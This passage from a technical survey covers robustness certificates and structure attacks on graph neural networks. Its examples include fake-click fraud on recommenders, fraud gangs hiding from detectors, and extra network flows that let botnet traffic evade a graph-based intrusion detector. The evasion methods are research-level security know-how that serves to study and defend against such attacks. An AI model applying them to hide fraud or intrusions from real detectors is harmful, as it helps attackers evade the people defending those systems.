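m\*(t) = min over G̃ in B(G) of the margin of node t on G̃

where B(G) contains every graph the attacker can reach. If m\* is above zero, the prediction is safe. There are far too many graphs to check one by one, so the usual approach is to compute a number that can't be higher than m\*. If that number is positive, so is m\*. If it is negative, nothing follows.

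### Changing words: a relaxation of the GCN

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first certificate for graph neural networks. It covers changes made to node features after training, with all edges fixed. The attacker may add or remove at most Q words in total among the nodes within two steps of the target, and at most q at any one node.

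ReLU makes the worst case harder to find, because a word's effect on the target's margin depends on whether the hidden values it feeds into are above zero. Without ReLU, each word would have a fixed effect, as in Nettack's surrogate, and the attacker would pick the most harmful words the budgets allow.

Zügner and Günnemann first compute the lowest value R and the highest value S that each hidden value h can reach before ReLU. If both are positive, ReLU changes nothing, and if both are negative, it returns zero. Only hidden values that could have either sign cause trouble. For these, the method lets the output be anything that satisfies

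max(0, h) ≤ output ≤ S(h − R)/(S − R)

With R = −1 and S = 3, for instance, an input of 0 has a true output of 0, but the relaxed problem allows any output from 0 to 0.75. Minimising the margin over this larger set is a linear program, and its minimum can't be above the true one. The relaxed problem also allows fractions of a word, but Zügner and Günnemann proved that this doesn't lower the minimum further.

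Any permitted solution of the linear program's dual, a companion problem, gives a lower bound on the original minimum, so the program does not have to be solved fully. Using default values for the dual variables takes about as much computation as running the GCN on the target's neighbourhood once per class. Using these defaults instead of optimising the dual lowered the largest Q that the method could certify by an average of 0.5 on Cora-ML, 0.2 on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed.

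The dual solution also gives a set of word changes, which the method then tries on the real GCN. If they change the prediction, the node is provably not robust. At every budget tested, the two checks together left at most 30% of nodes undecided.

The table gives results for Q = 12, as percentages. Accuracy is for the unlabelled nodes.

| Graph | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training |
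|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 17 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 91 | 83 | 83 |
| PubMed | 15 | 63 | 86 | 86 |

The robust version adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a node's certified margin falls below a threshold. Unlike adversarial training, this covers every permitted change, including those that no known attack would find. Unlabelled nodes get a lower threshold, since the model may be wrong about them and shouldn't become too confident.

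These gains are large, and accuracy hardly fell. However, the training raised the margins of the same unlabelled nodes that are counted in the table. The proofs for those nodes are valid, but they don't show how many new nodes the method would certify. Averages can also be misleading. On PubMed, the robustly trained model could withstand 48 changes for the average node, yet more than a third of nodes had no certificate for 12 changes.

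None of this covers a single false edge.

### Changing links in a PageRank model

Changing an edge alters how the network combines node features, which makes the worst case harder to compute. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) avoids much of this difficulty by using a model that handles features and links separately.

A small neural network first gives each node class scores from its own features. The model then averages these scores over the graph, using personalised PageRank as the weights. Imagine a walker who starts at the target t. At each step the walker follows a random link with probability α and otherwise jumps back to t. The weight of node v, written π(v), is the share of time the walker spends there, and the target's margin is

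margin(t) = Σ π(v) · r(v)

where r(v) is the margin that v's own features give. Edges affect only the walker's route, so the attacker's task is to steer the walker towards nodes with a low r.

In the four-node graph from the Nettack section, the target t and its neighbour a each have a margin of 1, and the linked pair x and y have −3 each. The walker visits only t and a, so the target's margin stays at 1. If the attacker adds a one-way link from t to x, the walker sometimes moves to x and can't leave x and y until its next jump. At α = 0.85, the value in the paper's experiments, the target's margin drops to −1.66. At α = 0.3 it drops only to 0.37, so the prediction doesn't change. Bojchevski and Günnemann likewise found that lowering α made many more nodes certifiable and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

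Their threat model starts from a list of "fragile" links that the attacker can switch on or off, and each node v has a budget b(v) for its outgoing links. The search for the worst graph is a standard method called policy iteration:

1. Start from any permitted choice of fragile links.
2. For every node, compute the margin that a walker starting there would collect.
3. At each node v, choose the changes, up to b(v) of them, that steer the walker towards the lowest values.
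4. Return to step 2 until the choices stop changing.

The result is the exact worst case, so every node without a certificate is provably open to attack. Even with 10,000 fragile links, the search took only a few rounds and finished in seconds.

A budget for the whole graph makes the problem much harder, because each change at one node leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that a fast exact method is unlikely to exist, since the problem includes the known hard problem of choosing the k new links that most raise a web page's PageRank. They instead relax the problem to a linear program, as with the GCN's ReLU, and get a lower bound.

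The models were considerably more resistant to attackers who could only remove links than to attackers who could also add them. Robust training, again using the certified margin, increased the share of certified nodes on CiteSeer by about 13% when the attacker could remove all but one of a node's links. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.70 to between 0.72 and 0.73.

An ordinary GCN doesn't allow the same separation, because the altered matrix Â multiplies hidden values that already depend on Â. The optimisation therefore contains products of unknowns, with ReLU in between. Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate for this case in 2020. According to *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020), both edge certificates work only for node classification and a small class of models. Both also need per-node limits to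 give their best guarantees.

### Randomised smoothing: a vote over noisy graphs

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann proposed a certificate that works with any model, because it uses only the model's outputs. It applies to a new classifier g built from the original one f:

g(G) = the class that f predicts most often for φ(G)

Here φ(G) is a randomly altered copy of the graph. If a large majority of these copies get the same label, a few deliberate changes to the graph can't change the majority label, because the random copies of the attacked graph overlap with those of the clean one.

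Earlier methods for discrete data flipped every entry with the same probability, which ruins a sparse graph. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so about 3.94 million pairs of nodes have no edge. A flip rate of 1% would delete about 80 genuine edges and add about 39,400 false ones, or 28 per node. The typical paper has fewer than six links, so false links would outnumber genuine ones by five to one. (The paper's own figure is 78,961 because it counts each pair in both directions.)

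Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two rates, p₋ for deleting an edge and p₊ for adding one. One of their experiments uses p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.00002. On the same Cora-ML graph, these rates would delete about 3,200 edges and add about 79.

The two rates also determine what the vote can prove. Suppose an attacker deletes one edge. The noise deletes that edge from the clean graph 40% of the time, and the resulting copies look just like noisy copies of the attacked graph. If more than 80% of all votes go to one class, fewer than 20% go to other classes. Even if all the votes for other classes come from that 40% of copies, the leading class still has a majority among them, so the attack fails.

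If the attacker instead adds an edge, the noise removes it in only 40% of copies. The false edge remains in the other 60%, but it appears in only 2 of every 100,000 noisy copies of the clean graph. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the votes about what the model does when the edge is there. At these rates, certifying a prediction against one added edge requires fewer than about 17 dissenting votes in a million.

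A higher deletion rate strengthens the certificate against added edges. At p₋ = 0.8 with no random additions, the noise removes a false edge 80% of the time, and a 63% majority is enough to certify one addition. At most three additions can be certified, because the noise removes four false edges together only 41% of the time, which is less than half. But at this deletion rate the average Cora-ML paper keeps about one link, so f has to classify papers with very little of the graph left.

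This imbalance is unfortunate because most attacks mainly add edges. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate for deletions still helps when the observed graph may already contain false edges. Deleting those edges recovers the clean graph, so a certificate that covers enough deletions proves that the model would have made the same prediction on the clean graph.

The guarantee takes little time to compute. It depends only on the vote share and the numbers of additions and deletions, r₊ and r₋, so the method sorts all possible noisy graphs into r₊ + r₋ + 1 groups, while an earlier method needed a number that could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes. Collecting the votes takes far more computation, since Bojchevski and colleagues classified a million noisy copies of the graph. They estimated the vote share from this sample, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence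 instead of certainty.

The next table shows how separate rates affect the largest number of word changes that the method could certify for a GCN, averaged over nodes.

| Noise | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for both | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% deletion, 1% addition | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% deletion, 1% addition | 12.65 | 4.94 |

For edges, separate rates made an even bigger difference, but the certificates were weaker. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three models they tested was really robust to edge changes. Of the three, GAT was the most robust to word changes, while APPNP, which separates features from links as the PageRank model does, was the most robust to edge changes.

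### Collective certificates: one graph against every node

All the certificates so far treat each node separately, as if the attacker could choose a new graph for each target. In a global attack, the attacker must use one altered graph against every node. Counting the separately certified nodes therefore underestimates how many predictions stay the same.

Suppose a graph consists of 100 separate copies of the four-node example, and the attacker may add one edge. In a GCN, one edge is enough to flip any one of the 100 targets, so none of them can have a certificate. But one edge can touch at most two copies, so at least 98 targets keep their predictions whichever edge the attacker adds.

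A collective certificate proves a statement of the second kind. In symbols,

min over G̃ of [ number of unchanged predictions ] ≥ number of nodes with their own certificate

and the method tries to find a good lower bound for the left-hand side. The gap between the two sides is widest when the attacker has a small total budget and each change affects only a few nodes.

In some cases the gap is narrow. In the PageRank model with only per-node budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that the worst graph for a given pair of classes is the same for every target. An attacker who wants "theory" papers classified as "neural networks" can therefore reach the worst case for all of them with a single graph. The worst cases conflict only when targets involve different pairs of classes, or when a total budget forces the attacker to choose between targets.

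*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) derives both single-node and collective robustness certificates for GCNs. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with sets guaranteed to contain them and tracks those sets through the network. The calculation is differentiable, so it can also be used for robust training.

### Poisoned labels and features: treating training as an equation

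A certificate against poisoning has to cover every model that could result from training on altered data, so the proof needs a way to account for them without training each one.

One shortcut comes from the theory of very wide networks. As a network's layers get wider, training moves each weight less. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network predicts a node's label from its similarity to the labelled nodes, as measured by a fixed formula called the neural tangent kernel. The formula depends on the features, the graph and the network's design, but not on the labels.

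Sabanayagam, Gosch and co-authors used this in 2025 to build LabelCert, a certificate against corrupted labels. Because the similarities stay fixed when an attacker flips labels, they could write the outcome of training as a set of constraints. They added a yes-or-no variable for each label the attacker might flip. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem with standard solvers, and its solution is the exact worst case.

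Gosch, Sabanayagam and co-authors developed the underlying approach in 2024 for poisoned features and backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later uses it to trigger a wrong prediction. Altered features are harder to handle than altered labels because they also change the similarities.

Both guarantees hold only for infinitely wide networks, so they don't strictly apply to any deployable network. The integer program also grows quickly. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives LabelCert's limit as 100 to 200 training labels in one place and as 20 to 40, with two classes, in another. With 20 to 40 labels, a 5% budget allows one or two label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the method to image datasets in 2026, with some loss of accuracy, but did not test it on graphs.

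### Poisoned edges: splitting the data and voting

The 2026 paper by Gosch, Chen and colleagues avoids analysing training altogether. Its starting point is a method for images that splits the training data into k parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned item lands in one part and can change at most one vote. If n₁ models vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against

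⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

poisoned items, or occasionally one fewer, depending on how the method breaks ties. With 50 votes against 22, that is 14. The number can never exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. On the image collection CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 1,000 parts gave a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test items that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps.

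For graphs, Gosch and colleagues assign each label or edge to a part according to the features of the nodes involved, so adding a false edge can't move any other edge to a different part. The proof assumes that the attacker can't change the features.

Splitting a citation network this way leaves too few labels or edges in each part. With 30% of Cora-ML's nodes labelled, each model gets about ten labels for seven topics if there are 80 parts, and about ten of the 7,981 edges if there are 800. Beyond roughly 30 parts, an edge-split ensemble was less accurate than a network that ignores edges, whose predictions false edges cannot change.

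The proposed remedy, ST-GPA, adds guessed labels and edges to each part. For labels, it spreads the known ones along the edges, then trains a model and adds its most confident predictions. For edges, it trains a model on the sparse part and links nodes that the model confidently places in the same class. Each part is filled in using only its own data, so a poisoned item still affects only one vote.

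With these additions, the ensembles' accuracy without an attack rose to around 80% when Gosch and colleagues split the labels, 76% when they split the edges and 67% when they split both. They call the method the first effective certificate of its kind for node classification. However, a network that used no links scored 68% to 74% on the four citation graphs, which left limited room for a useful guarantee from splitting the edges. On CiteSeer in their setup, that network was more accurate than an ordinary GCN, at 70.4% against 67.5%.

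The certified budgets are also small. With 800 parts, a certificate can cover at most 400 edge changes, and only for a node on which all 800 models agree. That maximum is almost exactly 5% of Cora-ML's edges, the usual budget for Metattack. When the attacker could change both labels and edges, the smaller graphs could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any certified accuracy remained after a single change.

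In a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% accuracy against flips of 5% of the labels, and LabelCert certified 68.7%. Against flips of 10%, ST-GPA certified 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%. The difference at 5% is weak evidence that LabelCert is better there, because ST-GPA's result varied by almost 18 points between runs.

ST-GPA works with any graph neural network, but its guesses rely on homophily. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class. It also has to train hundreds of models. Based on the paper's timings for Cora-ML, 800 edge parts would take about 25 minutes on one older graphics card, and longer if each part gets many guessed edges. On arXiv, the edge version needed too much computation to run usefully.

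It isn't clear how much robustness these certificates miss. Gosch and colleagues attacked the 800-part ensemble with edges that Meta-PGD had chosen to fool a single GCN, and the ensemble's accuracy barely changed. But this was a transfer attack. Nobody has yet built an adaptive attack, which would have to track how each edge affects the training of hundreds of models. The upper bound on the ensemble's robustness is therefore as uncertain as the early results for GNNGuard and SVD-GCN were.

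### Certified changes that should change the answer

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same when the graph changes. This isn't always desirable, because the correct label may change too. Certified accuracy doesn't account for this, because it is computed with the labels from the clean graph.

A certificate for any 14 edge changes in a graph also covers 14 changes that all involve one paper with two citations. If those changes were genuine, they would probably change the paper's correct label, and the certificate would then prove over-robustness.

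Limits on the changes at each node make this less likely, and the PageRank certificate can include these limits. Randomised smoothing and ST-GPA work with any architecture, but they count only the total number of changes, not where they fall.

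## Structure attacks beyond citation networks

On a citation benchmark, an attacker can usually add or remove an edge between any two nodes with equal ease. In a deployed system, an edge records an action, such as clicking on a product, accepting a friend request or sending a packet, and an attacker can fake only some of these actions. Companies have documented fraudsters who forge links this way. It is much less certain that forged links would defeat a deployed graph neural network, because researchers have mostly tested such attacks on stored data.

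### Forged clicks in an online shop

A click is among the easiest edges to add to a graph, since any account holder can create one alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, describe a fraud known as "Ride Item's Coattails". A group of accounts clicks on several popular products and one low-quality product. The recommender then falsely associates these products and starts showing the low-quality one to other customers. This is a structure attack, although designing it did not require gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, call it a common fraud on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site.

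The fraudsters' need to save money also makes them easier to detect. They create many clicks in a short time, so their accounts have unusually many links and form dense groups. Yu and colleagues built a graph neural network to detect such groups, and its F1 score was at least 13.8% better than those of earlier methods on this fraud. A filter based on Nettack's attacks would check the wrong accounts, because Nettack tends to select neighbours with few links.

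Research on attacking recommenders usually assumes that attackers can change only the data they control. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) represents the data as a matrix with a row for each user and a 1 for each product the user bought or viewed. The attacker can add and fill in rows for fake users but can't change those of genuine users. This amounts to node injection, and it works as poisoning because the recommender learns from past behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) cites demonstrations against YouTube, Amazon and Google search, but those attacks manipulated the services after training.

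An attacker may need several other edges to hide each useful one. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), software agents run the fake accounts. Some rate a few harmless items to find out whether the platform is suppressing their activity, some rate ordinary items to build a normal-looking history, and only the most trusted accounts promote the target.

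Prices are hard to find. For *Serf and Turf* (2011), researchers hired workers on a Chinese crowdsourcing site to post advertisements, with a budget of $15 per campaign on each network. In some campaigns, the workers had to use accounts with at least 3,000 followers. These figures are for posts rather than graph edges and are 15 years old, but they suggest that activity from established accounts was once very cheap.

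### Links that need someone else's consent

A Facebook friendship is harder to forge than a click because the other person has to accept the request. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes DEC, a Facebook system that uses this to find abusive accounts. DEC computes more than 20,000 features per account, largely by summarising the accounts and other items within two steps of it in the graph, and passes them to an ordinary neural network followed by decision trees, rather than to a graph neural network. The Facebook team was experimenting with graph neural networks but had trouble running them on a graph with billions of nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes a similar gap in many fields, where the highest-ranked designs on public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

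An attacker decides how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its genuine friends send. The attacker could try to befriend more genuine users, but many would refuse, and a large number of rejected requests is easy to detect.

Poisoning DEC would also take many accounts. Its final training stage uses about 120,000 benign accounts that human reviewers labelled, drawn from more than two billion users, so a given account has at most about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being included. Xu and colleagues at Facebook estimate that an attacker would need tens of thousands of accounts to plant examples in this set, and argue that rules and reviewers would easily notice so many. They didn't test this by attacking the system.

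During a month of deployment at Facebook, abusive accounts made up 3.8% of accounts on average. The DEC team estimates that the share would have been 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%. At least 97% of the accounts that DEC flagged were abusive. Facebook had previously seen adversaries adapt to new detectors within hours, but it had no such reports after DEC's launch, and the system's effect didn't weaken during the month.

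This is better evidence about real attackers than any benchmark provides, and it favours the defender. However, it is not a test against a determined expert, and a month is a short period. The argument about neighbours is also weaker if attackers befriend their own fake accounts, because they then control the neighbours' behaviour too.

### Simulated fraud gangs

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups of fraudsters who add nodes to hide their existing nodes from a fraud detector. They chose to add nodes because changing existing edges requires privileged access. The attack takes place after the detector has been trained, and the detector isn't retrained.

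The MonTi attack uses a transformer to generate the features and links of all the new nodes together. Every new node gets at least one link to a member of the gang, and the rest of the edge budget goes to the highest-scoring pairs. In the results below, the attacker trained MonTi against an ordinary GCN and then used it on three purpose-built fraud detectors. The figures are the percentage of the gangs' nodes that each detector classified as benign, before and after the attack.

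| Detector | News articles | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

Two of the three detectors already missed about half of the fraudulent news before any attack. On insurance claims from a real insurer, the attack increased the share of fraud that went undetected by only 2 to 12 percentage points.

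The attack looks least realistic on the news graph, where it does so much damage. Two articles are linked if the same group of users tweeted both. To link a new article to an old one, a forger would need several accounts to tweet both. If those accounts tweeted the new article and two old ones, they would also link the old articles to each other, which the simulation doesn't account for. Each new article could have dozens of links.

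MonTi also picks whatever feature values work best, without writing an article that would produce them. Choi and colleagues tested a version that instead copied the features of randomly chosen existing nodes. On the news graph, this version still raised CARE-GNN's error to 78.2%, but it raised the error of GAGA, the strongest detector, only from 21.7% to 25.7%. Most of MonTi's effect on GAGA therefore depended on being free to invent features.

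Attacks by larger gangs raised CARE-GNN's error more. It rose from 55.0% to 98.7% for gangs with more than 1,000 nodes, counting direct neighbours, and from 48.0% to 58.7% for those with at most ten. But the smallest gangs could add only one node and the largest could add many, so gang size alone may not explain the difference.

### How network traffic becomes a graph

It is clearer what an attacker can do in a computer network, because each edge corresponds to traffic that somebody has to send. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) studied software that searches a company's traffic for signs of an attack. A router passes packets to a program that summarises each communication as a flow, with its duration, number of bytes and so on. A second program builds a graph in which each node is an endpoint (an internet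 address and a port number) and each flow is an edge between two endpoints.

The detector, E-GraphSAGE, labels edges instead of nodes. Each edge is a network flow, which the detector classifies as malicious or benign using the flow's own details and information from the surrounding flows. Galli and colleagues trained 13 copies, each for one type of malicious traffic. Five were for botnets in the CTU-13 dataset, and eight for attacks such as password cracking in TON-IoT, which covers internet-connected devices. Each dataset had ten benign flows for every malicious one.

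The attacker has already taken over a machine inside the network and wants its malicious traffic to go unnoticed. The attacker assumes a graph-based detector is present but can't see its settings, training data or predictions.

### Adding traffic but never removing it

Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out which changes such an attacker could make. Deleting an edge would mean breaking into the flow recorder or the graph builder, which are among the best-protected parts of a network. Adding one is easy, since a single packet is enough to create a flow. They considered four ways to do it:

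- send harmless traffic from a compromised machine to random endpoints
- send malicious traffic from a compromised machine to random endpoints
- send traffic to endpoints that aren't yet in the graph, which adds nodes
- forge the sender's address so that the traffic seems to come from a clean machine

The experiments exclude the last attack because many networks block forged addresses. The other attacks leave the original malicious flows unchanged, so the intrusion still works. They change only what surrounds those flows in the graph, as an influencer attack does in a citation network.

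Adding harmless traffic reduced detection the most. One extra flow from each compromised endpoint often made E-GraphSAGE miss most of a botnet's traffic. A second detector, which represents flows as nodes and links those that share an endpoint, was more robust, but in most botnet tests it detected fewer than half of the malicious flows with more than five extra flows per endpoint.

The number of new communications does not seem negligible, although Venturi and colleagues describe it that way. Their test data for Menti, one of the botnets, has 201 compromised endpoints and 204 malicious flows, so one extra flow per endpoint adds about as many harmless flows as there are malicious ones. A typical source endpoint goes from having only malicious traffic to having half malicious and half harmless traffic.

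The same counts may explain why the detector for denial-of-service attacks was an exception, with no visible effect from harmless traffic. The denial-of-service data has 4,630 malicious flows, or about 23 per compromised endpoint, so one harmless flow hardly changes the mixture. The study suggests instead that the reason is that only 202 endpoints were compromised, but this is less likely because Menti has practically the same number and its detector collapsed.

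Using the graph makes a detector easier to evade by adding flows, but it helps against attacks that alter the malicious flows themselves. When Venturi and colleagues padded the malicious flows with extra bytes, packets and delays, a random forest that judged each flow alone detected only about 10% of the botnet traffic, while both graph-based detectors kept high detection rates.

### Training the detector on rearranged traffic

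Galli and colleagues responded with a simple form of adversarial training, citing its earlier successes with graph neural networks. The detector first trains on unaltered traffic for 100 rounds. For the next 100, the training data also includes copies of benign flows, with both endpoints replaced by ones that have very few links. The copies keep the original durations and byte counts, and the method adds more of them every 20 rounds.

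Unlike the min-max training described earlier, this method doesn't run an attack against the current model. Apart from random choices, the new edges don't depend on the detector's weights. The method therefore needs little compute, but the detector is never trained on the edges that would most degrade its performance.

The table gives the share of malicious flows detected. The last row averages the results over attacks of different sizes.

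| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-13, no attack, average | 0.940 | 0.953 |
| TON-IoT, no attack, average | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Menti, no attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Menti, extra harmless traffic | 0.027 | 0.926 |

The best result was for Menti, but the detectors for the Rbot and Murlo botnets, distributed denial of service and password cracking also improved markedly, though none became perfect. Galli and colleagues report those other results only as curves. On unaltered traffic, average precision fell slightly, from 0.980 to 0.974 on CTU-13. That is roughly 27 false alarms for every 1,000 correct ones, up from 20. The proportion of false alarms could be higher on real networks, which may have far more than ten benign flows for each malicious one.

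Adding malicious traffic was less effective than adding harmless traffic. Beyond a certain amount, the added malicious flows often made the detection rate rise again because they formed a pattern that the detector recognised.

Adding new nodes was the weakest attack and affected E-GraphSAGE only when there were more than 100 of them. But in the earlier study by Venturi and colleagues, 1,000 new nodes with 20 flows each reduced detection to nearly zero for almost every type of attack. In that study's design, one new node with one flow adds a single edge, while one extra flow per compromised endpoint adds 201 edges for the Menti botnet and 13,755 for Neris. The number of malicious flows that share an endpoint with the added harmless flows may matter more than whether the other endpoint is new.

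The researchers simulated all of these attacks by inserting them into recorded traffic. They also chose the attacks' destinations at random, so nobody has shown how the hardened detectors would perform against an attacker who knows about the training and picks endpoints accordingly.

### Logic problems with a known answer

In fraud and intrusion data, as in citation graphs, nobody can say exactly when added links should change the answer. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoided this difficulty in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* by attacking neural networks that solve mathematical problems.

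One of these is satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause must contain at least one true literal, which is a variable or its negation. For example,

(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃)

is true when v₁ and v₃ are true and v₂ is false. NeuroSAT, the network under attack, represents a formula as a graph with a node for each clause and each literal, and an edge wherever a clause contains a literal. Rewriting the formula means adding or removing edges.

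Some changes to a formula provably preserve whether it has a solution. If the formula has a known solution, the attacker can add or delete literals freely as long as every clause keeps one that is true in that solution. In the example, deleting v₂ and "not v₃" from the first clause leaves v₁, which is true, so the formula still has a solution. If a formula has no solution, adding clauses or deleting literals (while leaving at least one in each clause) can't create one, because these changes can only make the formula harder to satisfy.

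On Cora, the budget is meant to stop the attacker from changing a paper's correct topic, but it often fails. Here the correct answer stays the same however many permitted changes the attacker makes, so the budget only measures how far the new problem is from the original. The drawback is that the test excludes every change whose effect on the answer is unknown.

Geisler and colleagues say they rely on the PGD attack to choose the edges. Xu, Chen and colleagues developed this attack for graph neural networks in 2019, using fractional edges and projection onto the budget. Few papers state so plainly that they applied a structure-attack method to a different kind of discrete problem.

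Adversarially changing 0.2% of the literals made NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. With 5% changed, its accuracy on satisfiable formulas fell below 20%. Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting literals fooled the network in about 30% of cases.

Geisler and colleagues then trained the network for ten more rounds with some attacked formulas included, and compared it with one trained on 10% more ordinary data. The table gives percentage accuracy.

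| Formulas | Test | Ordinary training | More data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | Clean | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| | Attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables | Clean | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| | Attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |

Accuracy rose on both clean and attacked formulas, which fits the argument that accuracy and robustness don't conflict when the right answer is known. But the gains were small, and the network remained easy to fool. Geisler and colleagues suspect that it isn't expressive enough.

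### A route that changes in a known way

The SAT attacks never change the correct answer, so they can't show whether a model updates its answer when it should. Attacks on the second problem, the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, can show this. Adding a city always changes the best route, but under one condition the new best route is easy to work out.

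Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the best route, and the attacker adds a city Z. Visiting Z between P and Q lengthens the trip by

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

where d is the distance between two cities. If this detour is shorter than the one between any other pair of cities, the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. To see why, take any route through all the cities and remove Z. What remains is a trip through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best route, and putting Z back costs at least the smallest detour.

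For instance, suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and Z lies 0.1 outside the midpoint of one side. The detour along that side is 0.02. The next smallest detour, between two opposite corners, is 0.30. The best route therefore grows from 4 to 4.02, and no solver is needed to confirm it.

The attacker moves the new cities by gradient descent and discards any that break the condition. This changes coordinates instead of flipping edges, so it doesn't use PGD's method for edges. Five new cities fooled one network in most cases where it had to recognise that a route of a given length existed. A second network, which predicts the route itself, produced routes more than 2% longer than the shortest one on 20-city problems after the same number of additions. A simple rule that inserts the farthest city first comes within about 2.3% of the shortest route on unaltered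 problems, so under attack the network lost most of its advantage over a method that involves no learning.
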